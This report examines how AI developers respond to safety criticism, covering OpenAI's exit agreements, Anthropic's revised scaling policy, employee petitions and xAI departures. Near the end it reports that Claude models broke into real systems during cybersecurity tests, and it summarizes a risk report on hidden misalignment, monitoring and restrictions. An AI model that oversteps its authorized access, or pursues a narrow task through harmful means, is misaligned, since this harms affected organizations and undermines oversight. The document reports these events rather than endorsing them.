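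McDonnell and King argue that prosocial claims appeal to firms because, unlike a concession, they do not imply that the critics were right. But the researchers did not test whether firms that made more claims conceded less, so their study does not show that firms make these claims to avoid conceding. A company can do both, and might even publicize good news to draw attention away from a concession.

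Defensive measures can also have unintended effects. McDonnell, King and Soule followed 300 large American firms from 1993 to 2009 and found that those facing more boycotts and critical shareholder proposals were more likely to set up a board committee on social responsibility or start publishing a report on it. They compared firms that took these steps, 121 cases in all, with matched firms that had not. They measured openness by whether a firm accepted shareholders' proposals on social issues, let them go to a vote or asked the regulator for permission to exclude them. Firms that created a committee or report became more open relative to their matches, and the difference lasted at least four years. Part of the difference arose because the matched firms had become more hostile.

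This is probably because a report gives critics facts to use and a committee has members they can blame. Nike resisted complaints about sweatshops for years. It then began publishing such a report and created a committee in 2001, and later became one of the more receptive companies in its industry. An AI developer's safety framework could have a similar effect, because employees and outsiders can quote it when the company falls short, even if the company published it mainly for show.

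### Why a responsible image attracts boycotts

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that firms were more likely to face a boycott if they had a better reputation or had recently announced more socially responsible activities. A company that presents itself as virtuous creates expectations, so bad conduct is more noticeable. Activists also want publicity for their cause, and targeting a famous, admired company brings it.

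McDonnell and King describe a long campaign against Heinz in the 1980s by the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, which attacked the company because the fishing for its StarKist tuna killed dolphins. The institute's director did not expect to reduce Heinz's revenue, but he saw that a reputation for slaughtering dolphins would clash badly with the healthy and caring image the company wanted.

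Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an earlier version of the 2015 study for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, pointed out the unpleasant consequence that responsible firms come under pressure to improve further, while irresponsible ones attract less attention and have little reason to change. She also suggested that, because the study measured responsibility by what firms announced, activists may have targeted companies whose conduct did not match their press releases.

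This could help explain why critics attack Anthropic for weakening a promise that xAI's safety framework never contained. But irresponsible companies do not always escape attention. In the 300-firm study, the firms most hostile to shareholder proposals also faced the most boycotts and the most proposals, perhaps because they were larger and more often in the news. Activists don't seem to avoid a firm that resists them if it is famous enough. Baron's model doesn't account for this because it assumes that activists target a firm to change its behavior, when they may be content to use the firm to publicize their cause.

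### The politics of the people in charge

Activists also look at who runs a company. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014), in *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure*, studied when employees of major American companies formed lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender groups between 1985 and 2004, when joining one was risky. They judged each chief executive's politics from political donations. Employees were more likely to form a group under a more liberal chief executive, especially where the chief executive had more power or where the rest of the workplace was more conservative.

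*Organizational Political Ideology and Corporate Openness to Social Activism* (Gupta and Briscoe, 2020) examined responses to 558 protests against Fortune 500 firms between 2001 and 2015. Firms whose members leaned liberal conceded more often than those whose members leaned conservative. The difference remained after Gupta and Briscoe accounted for the politics of each protest's cause, which suggests that liberal firms were not just agreeing with liberal protesters. They propose that liberal decision makers more readily accept that their firm's activities are connected to the problem the protesters describe.

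Two companies under the same pressure may respond differently because their leaders disagree about whether the critics have a point. A leader's political donations are a poor way to predict the company's response, because AI safety does not divide people neatly into liberals and conservatives. Employees may also stay quiet under a powerful leader whom they expect to be hostile, and the leader then hears less criticism than the staff want to express.

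### Comparing the costs of conceding and refusing

Most of these findings fit a simple calculation. Suppose that a company's leaders care only about what each choice will cost the company. They should concede if the cost of conceding, C, is less than the harm they expect from refusing. To estimate that harm, they go through each channel, such as staff or customers, and multiply the probability that the channel turns against the company by the loss that would follow. Then they add up the results:

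C < (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + (p₃ × L₃) + …

Here p is the probability of a loss through a channel, and L is the size of that loss. The probability should include only the risk that conceding would remove. If some engineers will quit whatever the company does, their departure is no reason to concede.

The following two firms and all their numbers are invented. Conceding would cost either firm $5 million. Firm A depends on scarce staff and on customers who care about its reputation. Firm B's staff are unlikely to leave, and it would lose little if its customers left. Both firms have the same low risk of expensive trouble with regulators. The last column shows Firm B after a regulator opens a formal investigation.

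| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm B under investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 |
| Customers | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 |
| Regulators | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Expected loss from refusing | 9 | 2.65 | 20.65 |
| Cost of conceding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | Concedes | Resists | Concedes |

Firm B looks defiant before the investigation and cooperative after it, though its leaders have not changed their minds. Even a less threatening investigation would have been enough, because conceding is the cheaper choice whenever the probability of regulatory trouble is above about 0.11. Real investigations of AI companies could change their behavior in the same way, even if they persuade no employees or customers.

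A boycott can also damage a firm's political connections. McDonnell and Werner, in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, found that the political committees of boycotted firms gave less money to candidates afterward, and that candidates returned a larger share of it. A company that relies on friendly politicians could therefore be more likely to give way than its sales figures suggest.

The same arithmetic shows why a firm might make prosocial claims instead of conceding. If firm A could halve the probability in every channel by spending 0.2 on advertising its good works, its expected loss from refusing would fall from 9 to 4.5, or 4.7 including the advertising. Conceding would cost 5, so firm A would buy the advertising and refuse. Whether publicity reduces the risk that much is an open question, because McDonnell and King counted the claims but did not measure how well they worked.

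The channels affect one another more than the sum implies. A resignation can prompt a news story, which worries customers and gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, so a small probability in one channel may raise the probabilities in all the others. C can also vary. If conceding once encourages other activists to make demands, as Baron and Diermeier's reasoning suggests, C for the first concession includes part of C for the later ones.

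Some leaders don't make this comparison at all. A chief executive who is convinced that the critics are wrong, or who hates to be seen backing down, may accept a loss much larger than C. Another may agree with the critics and make the change before anyone applies pressure. The inequality would wrongly predict that the first gives way and the second does nothing. The research on political beliefs suggests that such convictions affect what companies do.

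The cost, C, also varies from one developer to another, even when critics ask them all for the same thing. Publishing a whistleblowing policy costs any of the five very little, but delaying a model can cost more. A developer with a lead of several months might delay and still release first, while one that is already behind could lose its remaining customers. On the other hand, the leading developer may have more revenue depending on each release, and a trailing developer may have few customers to lose. The cost also depends on what rivals do, which may be why the heads of the top three developers prefer a joint pause to pausing alone.

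## Employees and recruits

A developer that loses a leading AI researcher may struggle to replace them, and the researcher may well join a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that studied how to keep advanced AI from doing harm, quit in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024). Most of the boycotters and picketers in the sociologists' studies could not take anything so valuable from a company to a rival.

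Employees also see test results, internal memos and unreleased models that outside critics don't. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that outsiders may have no way except through employees to learn whether a company applies its voluntary safety standards, and that some dangers could emerge before a model's release. Journalists therefore take employees seriously, especially those who bring documents.

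Employees don't always want what safety critics want. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from employees and investors brought him back within days, and new directors with business and technology backgrounds replaced those who had removed him. Many employees also own part of the company, so they have a reason to dislike criticism that might lower the price of their shares before they sell. A deal that let them sell their stakes valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

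### Ways to object and the obstacles to each

Most employees worried about safety first tell someone inside the company. A reporter at Transformer who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try the official channel, and go to the press only as a last resort.

The main obstacle to objecting privately is the risk of dismissal. Most American technology companies employ people "at will" and can dismiss them without giving a reason. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a company's promise not to retaliate usually gives employees no right they can enforce in court. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and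 Exchange Commission, not just to their employer. California's AI transparency law of 2025, SB 53, gave AI workers more protection, but it covers fewer kinds of worker than a bill the governor vetoed the year before.

AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If almost everyone complains internally first, almost all retaliation cases will involve someone who did, so the figure does not show that complaining to a manager is riskier than calling a reporter.

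OpenAI has tried to make private objection easier. In January 2026 it replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024, with a 13-page one that makes AI safety a separate category of complaint and commits OpenAI to acknowledging complaints within two business days. AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. The policy still does not specify how employees can appeal to the board's safety committee if they disagree with the outcome. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision when AIWI's advice arrived, and the new text refers to SB 53, so AIWI's criticism may not have been the main cause. Another AI company, which AIWI has not named, answered the same campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer and The Information.

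Employees who criticize their company in an open letter are better protected than those who do so alone, because dismissing dozens of people at once would be awkward for the company, and the most nervous can sign anonymously. But confidentiality agreements prevent signatories from describing what they have seen, so the letters tend to discuss risks in general terms.

Employees who resign in public no longer have to fear dismissal. But they may still be bound by contracts that restrict what they can say, and may own shares that the company can threaten to take back. Recruits who turn down a job have signed nothing and have no shares to lose, but they know little about the company from the inside, and the company may never learn why they refused.

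### OpenAI's exit agreements

In early 2024, an employee who resigned from OpenAI received a letter and a contract called a General Release (OpenAI, 2024). According to the letter, anyone with vested shares (shares already earned through time at the company) had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them.

By signing, the employee gave up the right to sue OpenAI over nearly anything that had happened on the job, including retaliation and whistleblowing claims. The employee also promised not to make disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." This promise had no end date. The employee had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family. If the employee broke any of these promises, OpenAI could take back the shares and claim damages and legal fees.

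The contract allowed former employees to give information to government agencies, but it barred them from interfering with OpenAI's relationship with "current or prospective employees." A former employee who advised a friend to turn down a job at OpenAI might have broken that term, so the agreement could reduce refusals to join as well as public criticism.

Secrecy clauses are common in the technology industry. In an ordinary severance agreement, a company offers a departing employee extra money in return for silence, and an employee who refuses loses only that money. OpenAI instead threatened to take shares that people had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. People who signed could not talk about the agreement, so outsiders found it hard to tell who was bound. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from that period, therefore listed seven people who had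 said publicly that the terms did not apply to them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had refused to sign.

Piper wrote in Vox on May 17, 2024, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). The next day, Altman apologized on X, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post.

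The following Wednesday, Vox published company documents that cast doubt on this account. Altman had signed some of them, as had Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to Gizmodo and the Vox extract that Hasnain quotes. Kwon had told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. A letter he had signed stated the 60-day condition in plain language, though a signature does not prove that he read every clause.

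On the same Wednesday, Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting. On Thursday, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the changes. OpenAI promised not to cancel any vested shares, whether or not their owner had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kwon apologized for the distress the agreements had caused.

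Publicity was probably decisive. If Kwon's account is right, OpenAI knew about the problem for a month, then fixed it in less than a week once journalists and employees were asking about it. The company was also in a weak position, because Leike had just left, publicly complaining about its commitment to safety, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. Its behavior fits King's finding about companies whose reputations have recently suffered.

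The concession also cost OpenAI no money, since the company said it had never used its power over vested shares. Defending that power would have meant telling current employees that they could lose their own shares when they left. Few safety demands affect every employee's finances so directly, so a company that gave way in six days on this one might resist much longer over a model's release date.

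Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate the agreements, and in July insiders complained that the terms seemed to require staff to ask permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such disclosures. These complaints became public after the company had released its former employees, so they are more likely to have influenced the whistleblowing policy it published in October than to have prompted the release.

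### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had used some similar terms. In the summer of 2024, a critic alleged on an online forum that the company had asked employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a reply that the company had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had begun removing them on June 1 because they conflicted with its mission.

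McCandlish stressed that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested shares. That difference matters because a departing employee who refused to sign would have lost severance pay but kept everything already earned. He also said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Former employees objected that theirs had explicitly required secrecy. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement. The company would still honor agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other, an exception OpenAI had also made.

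In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF*, critics complained that Anthropic had backed down only after public criticism of OpenAI. The dates are consistent with this, because Anthropic began changing its contracts nine days after OpenAI released its former employees. Anthropic may have acted early to avoid a campaign of its own, as firms do in Baron's model. But it made the change quietly and did not admit to the old terms until someone accused it. If it had announced the change in June, its former employees would have learned sooner that they could speak.

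### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves. Whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet covered by any law.

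They asked the companies to make four commitments. A company should not forbid criticism about risks by contract or punish it by withholding vested shares. It should give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. It should let them raise these concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

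All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised not to enforce its old exit terms, so these employees evidently feared something else, perhaps dismissal or a stalled career. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who signed by name.

The companies have partly met the easier demands. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped most of their non-disparagement terms and later published whistleblowing policies. Meta, by contrast, used an arbitration clause to stop its former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical book about the company. The last demand would be much harder for any developer to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the internal channels had failed and could then reveal the company's secrets.

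### "Pacing the Frontier" as a measure of concern

Two years later, many more employees signed a much milder statement. "Pacing the Frontier," the petition of July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories worried that AI systems might soon do most of the work of designing their successors, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control.

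The employees who signed the petition did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause now. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the petition and argues that its careful wording allowed people to sign without agreeing on how serious the danger was. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy civilization, complained for the same reason that the wording was too soft.

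The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a deadly race and said companies had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. A colleague who signed as Vie McCoy did not favor stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. The number of signatures therefore shows how many employees wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, but not how many would support one.

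An early copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, counted the signatures for three of the companies slightly later and divided each count by the number of employees the company appeared to have on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reports Trask's figures.

| Company | Signatures in the early copy | Signatures in Trask's count | Employees on LinkedIn | Estimated share of staff |
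|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not counted | not counted | not estimated |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn counts anyone who claims to work at a company and misses employees without a profile. Trask found the signatures by searching the petition's web page for company names, which could count people twice or include someone who mentioned a company without working there. The Google figure is even less reliable, because Trask seems to have used the headcount of Google DeepMind alone, while the signatories included Google employees outside it, such as a security executive at Google's cloud business. The true share for Google DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%, and the share for Google as a whole would be much smaller.

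Errors in LinkedIn's staff counts are less likely to explain the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's estimated share is almost three times OpenAI's, so LinkedIn would have to overstate OpenAI's staff almost threefold relative to Anthropic's. But the two companies may employ different proportions of researchers and salespeople, and researchers may be more willing to sign.

Signing the petition was also easier at some companies than at others. Dario Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies formally endorsed it. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and some may have signed partly because their colleagues had. In 2024, by contrast, the OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter were criticizing their employer and hid their names.

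Meta's employees had less encouragement to sign the petition than Anthropic's. On the day it was released, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, had both signed. A signature from Meta is probably better evidence of personal conviction than one from Anthropic, though the 62 who signed are a tiny part of Meta's workforce.

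Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its employees may not have been worried, or may have been afraid to sign, or nobody may have circulated the petition there. The four companies in the table account for all but 18 of the signatures in the early copy, and many of those 18 came from other firms, such as the startup Thinking Machines.

The petition put little pressure on the developers, because only governments could do what it asked. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies could stop if they were so worried. The signatories had anticipated this objection and wrote that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down. That may be true, but it meant that OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse their employees' demand without changing anything.

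### Departures and a dismissal at xAI

xAI has lost many senior people without becoming noticeably more receptive to criticism. By February 11, 2026, six of its 12 founders had left, two of them that week, and at least six other researchers had gone within a few weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. The general counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of product engineering had left during the previous year.

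Former employees gave safety as one reason for leaving xAI. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarizes their interviews in The Verge. One said that many staff had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. One complaint was that people survived there by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

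Musk said xAI had reorganized to work faster and "had to part with some people." Other departures had no obvious connection to safety. One founder left for health reasons, and another started an investment firm. Some former employees used money from the SpaceX merger to start companies, and staff complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals. Anonymous interviews can show that safety bothered some of the people who left, but not how many would have stayed at a more careful company.

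Devin Kim, the engineer who sued xAI in June 2026, had worked on post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a finished model behaves. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders. His warnings concerned discriminatory content and information about weapons of mass destruction, according to The American Bazaar. Grok had praised Hitler on X in the summer of 2025, and Kim says xAI continued to put speed ahead of safety afterward.

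Barrientos reports in *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* that Kim's lawsuit accuses Jimmy Ba, one of the founders, of ignoring directives on safety. Ba led xAI's research and safety work and was among the founders who left in February. If Kim is right, at least one prominent departure removed someone who had resisted safety work despite leading it. These are one side's allegations, and xAI may have had other reasons to dismiss Kim.

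If xAI did fire Kim to silence him, it failed. He became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, and testified about Grok's risks at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*). But the dismissal may have discouraged people who remained at xAI from speaking out, and outsiders would have difficulty identifying anyone who kept quiet out of fear.

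### Whether leaving adds to the pressure

Much of the public criticism of the developers has come from former employees. Eight of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter had already left the company they were best placed to criticize. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, according to Fortune (2025). Under the old exit agreement, this filing might have put their shares at risk, so OpenAI's 2024 concession made later criticism easier.

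A company may become less responsive to criticism when employees who care about safety leave for a competitor. Suppose that two developers each have 1,000 employees, of whom 100 care enough about safety to object when something seems wrong. If 50 of them move from the first company to the second, their share of the staff falls to about 5% at the first and rises to about 14% at the second. Managers at the first company then hear half as many objections and have fewer resignations to fear, even though nobody has changed their mind.

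Something like this may have happened between OpenAI and Anthropic. Leike and Daniel Ziegler both signed "Pacing the Frontier" as Anthropic employees, and Ziegler also signed the "Right to Warn" letter as a former OpenAI employee. Anthropic's higher share of signatures could mean that worried researchers had gathered there, but its leaders' support for the petition could also explain it. OpenAI closed Leike's team after he left, so it lost an organized group of objectors as well as the group's leader.

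A researcher who has resigned can no longer pressure the company by threatening to leave, and a company that has survived one wave of departures may conclude that it can survive another. Departures are therefore most likely to produce a concession when many other employees are still deciding whether to follow, as they were at OpenAI in the week of the Vox report.

### Recruiting and retention

A bad reputation might do more damage by keeping talented people from applying, but OpenAI does not seem to have suffered much from this. In June 2024, just after the exit agreements became public, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that most employees seemed content and that jobs at the company were still highly sought after. By July 2026, about 10,500 people listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn, nearly twice as many as listed Anthropic. OpenAI could evidently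 still hire in large numbers, though that doesn't rule out a shortage of the few researchers who care most about safety.

Developers can also use money to overcome a candidate's doubts. New employees at technology companies usually work for a year before any of their shares vest. OpenAI shortened this to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. xAI had made a similar change that summer, and the two companies were also competing for the same small group of people.

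xAI's change suggests that Musk's company does worry about losing recruits, even though it has done little to satisfy safety critics. If better pay is enough to attract them, xAI has no need to offer better safety practices as well. Abolishing the wait has a side effect that may help dissenters, because a new employee who is alarmed by what goes on inside can now quit after a few months and keep some shares.

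Retention is a more serious problem for xAI, since it lost half its founders. Nolan warned at the time that further departures could worry investors and complicate Musk's plan to take the combined company public. SpaceX still went public in June, roughly when Musk had intended. Investors were buying a rocket and satellite business as well as an AI laboratory, so losing researchers probably mattered less to them than it would have at a company that only made AI models.

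## Stated missions and leaders' beliefs

Anthropic attracts researchers who worry about safety and xAI loses them, although the heads of both companies have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. Such warnings can affect a company's response to criticism in two ways.

If a company has made safety part of its public mission, a lapse looks like hypocrisy. Daniela Amodei explains in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the company's charter commits it to building advanced AI responsibly and for the lasting good of humanity. A critic can quote that commitment to a recruit or a journalist whenever Anthropic does something careless. The mission makes staff and customers more likely to turn against the company, whether or not its leaders believe in it.

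A leader's own beliefs matter even without public scrutiny, because they affect whether a criticism seems true to that leader. A chief executive who thinks AI could escape human control will probably take a warning about a failed test seriously even if it never becomes public, while one who considers the idea science fiction may see the warning only as a publicity problem.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

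Anthropic is a good test of the first effect because it turned its mission into a specific promise in 2023 and withdrew the promise in 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models gain dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models advance faster than the safeguards.

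Anthropic's restrictions always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

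Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without the promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a government's hackers from stealing a model, are now only recommendations.

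Anthropic still commits to delaying a model powerful enough to do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in two situations. It will wait if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worries many critics most.

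Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. According to Williams and Freund, no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

### The charge of a broken promise

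Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic's employees had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to abandon them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reproduces an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger now says he was only explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

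Ruben Bloom, another critic, said this had happened before. Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, its defenders pointed to the scaling policy as the reason not to worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before any model made the decision unavoidable.

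In its defense, Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It also said that the federal government had lost interest in safety rules and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition."

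Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argued that the old policy gave the company a bad incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In the discussion of his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that few people had said exactly who promised them what. One reader pointed out that Dario Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, as would Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei. That gives both men a motive to avoid a pause, but it does not make Karnofsky's argument about incentives wrong.

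Anthropic explained far more than it conceded. According to its change log, on April 2, after comments from readers, it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which commits it to nothing. Anthropic wrote in the log that this had always been true. Later that month, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work, because the policy required outside review only in rare cases. The change partly met that complaint within about two months, though Anthropic did not say what had prompted it.

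The Future of Life Institute asked for the promise back in July. As of December 2, the latest version of the policy that Anthropic listed was from July 8, and Amodei was still describing a pause in AI development as undesirable.

The original policy probably affected Anthropic's conduct while compliance was manageable. The company says it developed filters against bioweapons requests to meet its own standard, and it activated the required safeguards in May 2025. It rewrote the policy when the next steps looked likely to make it fall behind competitors. Williams and Freund observe that the pause promise had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. By withdrawing the promise early, Anthropic accepted criticism then but weakened any later charge of hypocrisy. A mission can expose a company to reputational damage when it breaks its word, but the company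 can limit that damage by promising less.

### The argument that safeguards made a pause unnecessary

In a Risk Report published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Two weeks earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Four days after the report, OpenAI paused some of its own work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two.

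In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much in secret, and that their known misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is unlikely to cause much harm. It considers severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that nobody has noticed, very unlikely. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic relies on monitoring and restrictions to prevent a catastrophe, which it thinks are likely to succeed.

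Anthropic rates its protections as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has hidden misalignment that affects everything it does. Its case against pausing therefore depends partly on those protections and partly on its judgment that no such model exists. A critic who distrusts that judgment has little reason to accept Anthropic's case.

Anthropic also published facts that helped its critics. Because of the break-ins, it raised its estimate of the risk that models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions. The estimate went from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Such filters are among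 the few protections Anthropic had promised to keep whatever its rivals did, though the policy allows exemptions for trusted users.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, did a limited outside review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, using only the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing from the company.

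On August 31, Anthropic went further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also described changes to its practices. This is consistent with the case against pausing, because a fault can need fixing without threatening a catastrophe. An embarrassing failure prompted Anthropic to make a concession on present harm, but the decision about pausing remained entirely its own.

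### Amodei's measures of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's denial that any security or safety incident caused the delay.

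Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. The reasoning is that AI now helps build its successors, so using each new model later should delay the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as a small step toward the speed limit that Amodei wants the government to impose.

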